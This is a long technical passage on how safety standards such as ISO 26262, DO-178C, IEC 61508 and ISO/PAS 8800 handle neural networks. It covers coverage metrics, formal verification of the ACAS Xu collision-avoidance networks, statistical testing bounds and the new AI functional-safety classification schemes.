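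The result depends partly on whether the max function counts as a branch. The strictest of the three coverage measures in ISO 26262, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Cheng and colleagues point out that if the neurons use a smooth function instead of max, one test satisfies MC/DC. With max, each neuron is either on or off, so the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron and reaches about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons. They therefore call MC/DC intractable for such networks. That is a little too strong, because MC/DC does not require every combination, but the gap between one test and a vast number shows that the measure fits neural networks badly.

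The two safety experts Henriksson and colleagues consulted thought that existing tools could already measure branch coverage and MC/DC, but that it did not matter whether a network had full branch coverage.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

The obvious amendment is to measure how much of the network the tests cover, rather than how much of the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. In most of the systems tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

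Their tool alters images both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the images. The tool found thousands of errors this way. For example, Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network correctly turned left in one image but turned right into a guardrail in a slightly darker version.

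Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one, DeepGauge, which divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC and proved that one of their measures is more demanding than neuron coverage.

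It also takes more computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models*, a 2026 comparison of these measures, gives the computation required as proportional to s(s − 1)m², where s is the number of tests and m the number of neurons. With 1,000 tests and 100,000 neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁶ steps. For smaller networks, engineers can use DNNCov, a tool from *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) that calculates six such measures, including an adapted MC/DC.

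A high score may not mean much. In the braking example, the daylight test activates one neuron and the road marking test activates the other, so the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage but still miss the case of the pedestrian at dusk.

Research on real networks has been discouraging too. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues from preliminary experiments that tools such as DeepXplore probably find errors by searching for inputs that fool the network, not by raising coverage. The other 2019 paper found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

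*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven test generation finds fewer defects than gradient-based methods, which use how the network's output responds to small changes in the input. But retraining with the gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so those tests may still be useful. The debate was still going on in 2026, when Kim, Humbatova and colleagues critically reviewed one of the newer measures in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

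Salay and Czarnecki kept the coverage clause in their redraft and suggested that measures like neuron coverage could achieve its purpose. In hindsight, this is the weakest part of their proposal. A high neuron coverage score would be poor evidence in a safety case, and a committee would do better to follow Cheng and colleagues and drop the coverage requirement for the trained network. The requirement would still make sense for the code that runs the network.

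### What is a pedestrian?

A more serious objection to amending the standard predates all of this work. In 2012, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch, pointed out in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* that each level of the V is supposed to refine the level above. If every refinement is correct, code that meets its specification also meets the safety goal. But the developers of a camera system have only samples to work from. Even thousands of hours of classified driving video cover a small part of what can happen, and nothing specifies the right answer for the rest.

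They compare this to fitting a straight line to points that lie on a sine curve. Between 0 and 0.2, for instance, the line y = x stays within 1% of sin x, but at x = 3 the line gives 3 while sin x is about 0.14. A developer who has only the points near zero cannot tell that the line is wrong farther out.

Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules can only partly define such human categories, which also need examples. If so, the process in ISO 26262 has no proper starting point, and rewording the later clauses will not supply one.

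Conventional systems have a milder version of the same problem. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a German court case about an airbag whose designers had in effect defined an accident as a certain amount of acceleration. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag went off, and the car crashed, even though the software had met its specification. The researchers argue that engineers can examine a simple rule like this in advance and estimate where it will fail, but not when the rule emerges only from training.

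Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to keep ISO 26262 and add a limit on how often a system may violate a safety goal, similar to the limits the standard already sets for hardware failures. Developers would list the conditions that confuse a sensor, test combinations of them, estimate the rate of violations with a stated level of confidence, and keep monitoring cars after sale. For a radar that sometimes mistakes a drinks can for a car, they might estimate how often a can lies at an angle and distance that cause this mistake.

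### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification with a set of requirements for the data and the strongest partial specification that developers can write.

A partial specification can contain necessary conditions, which every pedestrian must meet, such as being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. It can contain sufficient conditions, such as having a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected and standing up. It can also list changes that should make no difference. If F is the detector and g is a function that adds snow to an image, then

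F(g(I)) = F(I)

should hold for every image I. Unlike a test set, a condition of this kind covers an unlimited number of images. Developers can use it to generate training data, to check the finished network, or to monitor it on the road.

These conditions are weaker than they look. Salay and Czarnecki recognise that "leg" and "arm" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A shop-window mannequin meets the sufficient condition, while someone in a wheelchair does not. The height limit was 9 feet in the earlier paper, which suggests that even the easiest condition involves some guesswork.

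A filter based on the rule can also discard correct detections. A camera system has to calculate a person's height from their size in the image and their estimated distance, so if it overestimates the distance by 50%, someone 1.8 metres tall appears to be 2.7 metres tall and is filtered out.

Data requirements fill some of the gap. Developers would divide the possible inputs by factors such as lighting, distance and clothing, and collect more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. But ten factors with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations, and developers can include only the factors they think of. SMIRK's data requirements did not prevent its trouble with the construction worker. Salay and Czarnecki admit that it is less clear how to deal with inputs unlike anything in the data.

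Salay and colleagues doubt that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. They would therefore also require safeguards in the architecture, such as a second pedestrian detector that uses a different type of model and different training data. A disagreement between the two detectors would indicate a possible mistake.

All this gives developers a starting point and preserves the link from hazard to test. It does not determine the right answer for every image, so some errors remain, and the standard has no rule for what error rate is acceptable in software. Salay and Czarnecki read the standard as treating every failed software test as serious at every ASIL, although a trained network will nearly always fail some. They say the acceptable error rate should follow from the ASIL but give no figures.

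A workable amendment would have to supply those figures, much as Spanfelner and colleagues proposed, and allow for a safety-critical software component sometimes being wrong. That would change the standard's principles as well as its wording, but a replacement standard would have to make the same change.

### Networks that drive the whole car

The case for amendment is weakest for end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes that a system consists of components with separate functions, so that assessors can understand it piece by piece. An end-to-end network has no separate lane detector or route planner. Researchers may find parts of it that seem to do those jobs, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. When DAVE-2, an end-to-end network, steered towards the guardrail, there was no lane-detection component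 to inspect.

Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning. In their conclusion they went further and recommended allowing it only at the component level. Their grading of the 34 techniques and the 2018 redraft both assume this restriction, so neither shows that an amended Part 6 could cover an end-to-end system.

Not all carmakers have limited neural networks to individual components. In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers driver-assistance software that uses an end-to-end network on city streets. ISO 26262 could not have prevented this, because it is voluntary. Volkswagen's software company, CARIAD, says it develops performance measures for particular driving scenarios as objective criteria for releasing a system, which is closer to what Salay and Czarnecki had in mind.

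A manufacturer could still put a safety cage around an end-to-end network and apply ISO 26262 to the cage, but nearly the whole safety argument would then depend on the cage.

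## How far better verification can go: the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Under the amendments that Salay and Czarnecki drafted, an assessor would still have to judge whether a particular network is good enough. A mathematical proof about the network would leave less to judge, and if researchers could prove enough about any network, the existing standards might need very little change. Borg and colleagues doubted that incremental science alone could get that far. Researchers have been trying since 2017 to verify a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and their results are a good way to check.

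### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, one version of its planned successor, gives turn instructions to unmanned aircraft. Its designers used a computer to generate the rules instead of writing them by hand. They described encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of how likely each situation is to follow from another after each possible action. From this model, they calculated a score for every instruction in every situation and stored the scores in an enormous table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the best score.

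The table is too large to store on the aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw version at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version thinned out by a factor of about 180 takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that together they need less than 3 megabytes.

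Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous instruction. The designers chose nine values for the time, combined them with the five possible previous instructions, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. It has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights, compared with about 7.5 million weights in SMIRK's pedestrian detector. It scores the five possible instructions, and the system selects the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, or a weak or strong right turn.

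### What Reluplex proved

The invented braking network from the previous section shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Its inputs were x₁, how upright an object is, and x₂, how strongly it stands out, and the car brakes if the output y is above zero. Suppose engineers want to prove that the car brakes whenever x₁ is between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ is between 0.8 and 1. Over that whole range, the first neuron's sum, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2, is at least 0.6, so the max function leaves it unchanged. The second neuron's sum, −2x₁ + x₂, is at most −0.8, so the max function turns it into zero. That leaves

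y = (2x₁ + x₂ − 2) − 0.5 ≥ 0.1

and the car always brakes. No finite set of tests could establish this.

A proof is harder when a neuron is on for some inputs in the range and off for others, because it then has to split into two cases. With 300 neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of the splits. An engineer writes the opposite of the desired property as a set of inequalities, and Reluplex searches for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if Reluplex establishes that none exists, the property is proved. The program builds on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It lets neurons' values temporarily violate the max rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times.

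One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the team checked, in just under eight hours. The table gives this result and five others.

| Property in plain words | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
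| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
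| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | Refuted for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

Over all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five questions.

The counterexample to the last property in the table revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table's, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. The 35 counterexamples about the worst option were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided this was acceptable. So even for a system with seven well-understood inputs, engineers had specified a requirement they did not really need.

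### From hours to seconds

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the July 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu part of the competition checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three of the 13 tools answered every question, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

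One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 questions in the published timings. These questions apparently concern the same property that Reluplex took 110 hours to check on 41 networks, or nearly three hours per network. PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but faster hardware can hardly explain a several-thousand-fold speedup. The best tools now rely mostly on the kind of reasoning in the braking example. They calculate a range for every neuron, layer by layer, and split the problem into smaller pieces wherever the ranges are too wide to give an answer.

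The tools can also handle much larger networks. The winning tool proved all 18 of the competition's properties for an image classifier with 138 million weights.

A regulator would still have reason to be careful with these tools. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The second-placed tool, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so a proof can be wrong about the running network when two scores are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues suggest that the competition should eventually require tools to write out their proofs so that others can check them.

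### Do the aircraft actually miss each other?

Each of these properties concerns a single network output. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them, which is much harder to analyse. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the safety of two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Results for the full set of 45 networks were weaker.

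Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the networks under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They started from every way the two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other without vertical separation, and worked backwards second by second to find out whether the system could have led them there. To keep this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the network. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on all the relevant ones, however large the network is.

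Bak and Tran usually found a collision within a minute. When they replayed the cases without the rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but does not get out of the way in time. They think a longer range might solve this, so the fault may lie more in the original design than in the networks.

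They did prove that the rounded version is safe at all intruder speeds when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision.

Verification worked very well here, but its results gave a regulator a reason to refuse the system. A network can satisfy nearly all the properties its engineers thought of and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

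Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, take a simpler approach with the two open-source systems. They compare the network with the lookup table at every grid point and store the entries the network gets wrong in a small correction table, which the system checks first. If the original table had a million entries and the network got 97% of them right, the correction table would need 30,000. Together, the network and correction table always agree with the original table at the grid points. They are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

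This should appeal to a certifier, because the table is a complete requirement and the engineers have checked every line of it. But the check does not cover situations between the grid points, and the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones. A perfect copy of the table also reproduces any mistakes in it.

### Proofs about camera images

ACAS Xu is a favourable case because it has few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and a table of the right answers. A camera network has neither advantage. A 640-by-480-pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from any one of them whether there is a pedestrian in the picture.

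What researchers usually prove about image networks is robustness to small changes. For a particular image I, they show that the network gives the same answer for every image I′ with

|Iᵢ′ − Iᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

If ε is 1/255, each value can change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This definition does not require the answer to be correct. A detector that never finds pedestrians gives the same answer for every image, so it is perfectly robust. If a detector misses a child at dusk, a robustness proof for that image shows only that it would also miss her in a slightly noisier version of the image.

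Even this limited property is often false or too hard to prove. The 2026 competition included three networks for recognising traffic signs, two of which classify more than 95% of German signs correctly. The tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 robustness questions about these networks and proved robustness in none of the other nine.

Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition correctly classifies 83.5% of test images, which are small pictures of everyday objects, and the winning tool could prove robustness to changes of up to ε = 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Accuracy this low would be unacceptable in a car's pedestrian detector.

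A more promising idea is to give a camera network a few meaningful inputs. In one set of competition problems, a second network generates the camera's view of a taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, and nine tools answered all 60 questions about it. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. Engineers would have to show that these include everything a real camera might record, such as a wet surface reflecting the sun, and that is as hard as showing that a training set is complete.

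A large number of inputs does not by itself prevent verification. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor readings, and seven tools answered all 62 questions about them. Engineers know what each reading means, so they can write down how the estimate should respond when that reading changes. For a camera network, stating what to prove is harder than handling the number of inputs.

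### How many hours of testing would be enough

Where engineers cannot prove that a network is safe, they can try to measure how often it fails. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in any hour and gets through n independent hours without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p once this chance is no more than 5%:

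(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The table applies this to three failure rates that the FAA uses as guidelines.

| Failure rate per flight hour | Severity of the failure | Hours without a failure | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
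| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A large company could realistically test for the first rate but not the last. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have reconciled selected machine-learning systems with aviation's conventional process up to level C, the level for major failures. A safety cage would relax the rate the network itself has to meet, provided the two fail independently.

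The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service. Flying a camera system for 300,000 hours over desert gives little evidence of how it will perform in fog. Repeated flights along one route are not independent, because they contain much the same scenery. If the system fails once during the tests, the team needs about 4.7/p hours instead of 3/p. If the team retrains the network to correct the failure, strictly speaking the count starts again, because the network is now a different one.

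ACAS Xu shows that a clean test record can hide faults. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations of aircraft approaching each other vertically. A batch contained 0.07 collisions on average, so most batches contained none. By the 3/p rule, a clean batch supports a claim of fewer than two collisions per million encounters. That claim would have been true, but Bak and Tran's other method quickly found faults in the system. The simulations also drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole permitted range, so they do not measure the collision rate in real traffic.

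For networks with few inputs, engineers may be able to calculate a failure rate instead of estimating it from tests. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that finds upper and lower limits on the probability of an unsafe output, and applies it to the ACAS Xu networks. The calculation still requires realistic probabilities for the inputs.

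### What theory can guarantee

The generalisation bounds that Vidot and colleagues describe might seem to offer a way around all this testing. In a simple version, the margin between the true error rate and the error rate on the training data is

ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If a network has k weights and the computer stores each as a 32-bit number, N is 2 to the power of 32k.

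With δ at 5%, ε is about 9.1 for a network the size of SMIRK's detector trained on a million images. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is within 910 percentage points of the training error rate, which is uninformative because the two can't differ by more than 100. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1.4 billion examples even for one of the small ACAS Xu networks. Tighter bounds exist, but without further assumptions, n examples cannot support a claimed error rate much below 3/n.

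The bound becomes useful when engineers apply it to a finished network and fresh test images. N is then 1, because there is only one network to consider, and about 18,400 images give a margin of one percentage point whatever the network's size. This is a respectable result for a single image, but it is far from a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1% would mean 360 wrong answers an hour. Combining successive images helps, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one image often misses the same pedestrian in the next.

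In two joint projects between 2019 and 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, studied how to use such guarantees. Their examples were a camera system for landing and one for spotting other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process, which adds stages for data, training and the verification of both to the conventional V-shaped one. Engineers pass the network's test results, including the failures, to the safety assessment, which also takes account of monitors and of filtering across successive images.

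Cima and colleagues attach two conditions to the guarantees. The inputs in service must follow the distribution that the engineers identified during development, and a monitor should check this. Teams must also take care when testing several networks on the same data. If a team tries 100 networks and keeps the best, N is 100, and the number of test images needed rises from 18,400 to about 41,000.

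### Software with an error rate

Even a correctly implemented network gives some wrong answers. But DO-178C assigns no probability of failure to software, so a network's error rate has no obvious place in the standard, even if it can be estimated reliably.

The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning as "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to conventional software, and lists probabilistic assessment as the first of seven main challenges for certification. It comes from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways.

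This doesn't mean that a network with frozen weights behaves randomly. The white paper traces the errors to three sources in the learning process: the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right function exactly, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and training may stop at weights that are not the best available. More careful programming would not remove these errors, so certification would have to limit how often they lead to a wrong output, much as Spanfelner and colleagues proposed for cars. Delseny and colleagues think new practices should develop incrementally and by consensus, as DO-178C and ISO 26262 did, rather than from nothing.

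### Missing methods and missing rules

Part of the gap between networks and standards is scientific. Nobody can prove that a camera network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write down exactly what to prove. Testing alone cannot show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can be sure that a set of test images represents everything the camera will encounter. Amending an old standard or writing a new one cannot solve these problems.

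For small networks with meaningful inputs, the main obstacle to certification is a lack of agreed rules. Engineers can prove many properties of an ACAS Xu network in seconds, or check the network against a table point by point. DO-178C's supplement on formal methods was published six years before Reluplex. An applicant would need a regulator to agree on which tools to trust, which properties to prove, and whether the proofs can replace structural coverage.

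Better verification can give a regulator more information about the risk of error, but the regulator still has to decide what error rate the rules should allow. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) set out for the FAA the kinds of evidence an applicant could provide for a neural network, from data quality to formal proofs. They leave open how much evidence would be sufficient at each level of criticality.

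## How industrial and car standards committees extended their existing standards

Manufacturers were already putting neural networks into warehouse robots and cars when the committees for industrial and automotive safety published their first documents on the subject in 2024. The committees went ahead although researchers still have not agreed on how much evidence is enough. Both kept their existing standards and wrote new text to accompany them.

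### One row about AI in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and hardly mentions AI. Its software part consists largely of tables that recommend techniques for each SIL, with one row in the software architecture table covering "artificial intelligence – fault correction". In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, an engineer writes that the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels.

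The row is narrower than that summary suggests. As *AI at work* (2021) points out, it concerns AI that corrects errors in a system, and in Part 7 of the same standard the committee described AI as a very efficient way to predict and control faults. The committee was presumably not thinking of a network that detects people in camera images, so neither passage is much help to an assessor who has to judge one.

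### Sorting AI by what the old standards can handle

A joint committee of ISO and the IEC tried to fill this gap with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report contains only guidance, so nobody can formally comply with it. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), courts treat such documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so the report may still carry weight.

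The committee sorts AI technology by how far the existing functional safety standards can deal with it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Class | Do the existing standards work? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | A small network whose output range engineers can prove |
| II | Partly, and engineers can name extra methods for the rest | A camera-based person detector |
| III | No, and nobody knows of methods that would reduce the risk enough | A large language model that decides whether a machine may restart |

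A class applies to one piece of technology, and a product usually contains several. The libraries that multiply a network's weights are ordinary C++ code, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, so they are Class I even if the trained model that uses them is Class II or III.

A small network might set a robot arm's top speed based on the distance to the nearest person and the weight of the arm's load. Using tools like those for the ACAS Xu networks, engineers might prove that it never sets a speed above 0.25 metres per second when someone is within a metre. TR 5469 lets engineers treat a trained model as Class I in some cases where they can analyse and verify what it has learned. But the proof has to cover everything the safety function must do. If the arm also has to slow down early enough and nobody has proved that it does, the network is not yet Class I.

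The camera detector is similar to one of the committee's examples, a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. A network uses camera images to estimate how far away everything in view is. Conventional software then checks these distances and stops the robot if something is too close. The committee puts this network in Class II, along with a DNN that processes a car's camera images.

To justify this, the committee lists properties the network should have, such as robustness, and looks for methods that address them during data collection, training and output generation. One property in the car example is "specifiability", which raises the question of how to specify what a pedestrian looks like. The committee answers this by specifying the dataset and the labelling. For instance, two people might independently mark the lane boundaries in every image, and a third might repeat the work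 for a random 10% of them.

These precautions are sensible, but the committee's reasoning is rather lenient. A network qualifies as Class II if engineers can identify methods for each property, and the committee does not show that the methods in its examples reduce the risk enough. For specifying the car's dataset, it lists manual curation and active learning, in which the model helps choose the images that people label next, but neither method defines a pedestrian.

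The committee gives no worked example of Class III. A language model that reads maintenance workers' messages and decides whether a machine may restart would probably be in Class III today. Its input could be any sentence, so engineers would struggle to define its operating conditions or a representative test. The class depends on what methods exist, so such a system could move to Class II as research advances.

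### Grading the uses

The risk also depends on what the AI does. The committee therefore adds a scale of usage levels, shown here with examples from an imaginary warehouse.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety system | A network decides when the robot must stop |
| A2 | Is part of a safety system but makes no such decisions | A network reports that a sensor is wearing out |
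| B1, B2 | Helps develop the safety system (B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not) | A tool helps write the stopping software |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends robots near people, so they must stop more often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A stock-counting program runs on an isolated computer |

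At level D the existing standards are enough for every class, including Class III. As with the safety cage, this requires strict isolation. Even a language model that schedules deliveries is at level C if its schedules send more robots into crowded aisles, and the committee knows of no adequate methods for Class III at that level.

Only level D allows a system to go on learning in service. At all the other levels, training has to finish during development.

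For Class II, the committee's table lists "appropriate set of requirements" at every level from A1 to C. An engineer has to work out that set from the rest of the report, which is mostly a literature review. The scheme is useful for deciding whether IEC 61508 is enough by itself, but much less useful for deciding how many images to test or what error rate to accept.

### Finding people without defining them

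The committee also went through the software techniques in IEC 61508 one by one, much as Salay and colleagues had done for ISO 26262, and reached similar conclusions. For example, coding standards suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model.

The annex with these comments also mentions a way to avoid having to define a pedestrian. Standards for industrial protective sensors already specify person detection in physical terms. For example, they may require a certain number of pixels or measurement points to return a value within a stated tolerance. This approach works for any technology, and someone in a wheelchair presents no special difficulty.

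A warehouse can use such a definition because stopping for a cardboard box wastes only a few seconds. The same rule would be unsuitable on a motorway, where needless braking is dangerous.

### Does the scheme fit every AI system?

Ladkin mainly objects to how the committee describes an AI system. In the wording he quotes, a model holds knowledge about the world and an algorithm uses it to produce an output such as a prediction. He contrasts this with adaptive control. In a 1990s NASA project, pilots flew an MD-11 airliner using engine thrust alone, while a neural network in the feedback loop translated their usual control movements into thrust commands. Ladkin concludes that the report does not apply to such designs.

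Ladkin's argument is only partly convincing. Ladkin acknowledges that prediction is just one example of an output, and the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted describes a model and its parameters, which would fit a control network well enough. The report still offers no route for the MD-11 controller, but the reason is that its network kept learning in flight, which the usage levels rule out for anything that can affect safety.

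He mentions in passing that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and that the obvious alternative, statistical testing, is controversial for safety-related software. This point is more troubling, because much of the evidence for a Class II network has to be statistical.

### The next edition of IEC 61508

ISO and the IEC are now developing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can contain requirements as well as advice. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* contains the requirements, and work on it began in May 2024. Part 2 contains guidance. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

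The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to TS 22440. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the draft standard will apply as it stands to Class I software, and with the additional requirements in TS 22440 to Class II software. It will not cover Class III software, although companies can still apply a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

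Voting on Part 1 of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The third edition formally "cancels and replaces" the second, as every new edition does with its predecessor. The IEC lists the clarification about AI alongside changes on human factors, security and staff competence. The new edition therefore amends the existing standard and refers to a supplement, TS 22440. The obvious weakness is that if TS 22440 comes out later than the new edition, companies with Class II software will have to wait for the requirements they are meant to follow.

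The working group behind *Railway Applications*, the European railway software standard, is taking a more cautious approach. It plans an amendment with guidance and examples for AI in areas that are not safety-critical. Such an amendment is much easier to write because it avoids the difficult cases.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

The car industry had already dealt with part of the problem before it turned to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 ("Safety of the intended functionality"), published in 2022, covers cases in which nothing malfunctions but the design is inadequate for the conditions, such as when low sun washes out the camera image. It applies to functions such as emergency braking, where safety depends on sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings.

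Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. They distinguish known hazardous scenarios from undiscovered ones. If they know that a detector struggles in low sun, they can add a radar, improve the software, or disable the function in those conditions. They search for undiscovered hazards by driving and simulating a wide range of situations until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

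Engineers in the SMILE workshops had asked whether a DNN's misclassification could count as a hardware failure. ISO 21448 is a natural fit for such errors because it lets engineers treat them as weaknesses of the function rather than as hardware failures or bugs. However, the standard is not specific to AI and has no full process for training data.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published that process in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to produce and less formal than a full International Standard. According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 "tailors or extends" the two existing standards. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover outputs that are not good enough. It leaves the hazard analysis to the existing standards.

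*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) illustrates this division by applying ISO 26262 and PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. It describes the first step as deciding where ISO 26262 still applies and where engineers need to tailor it. PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models. The study did not need ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector would need all three documents.

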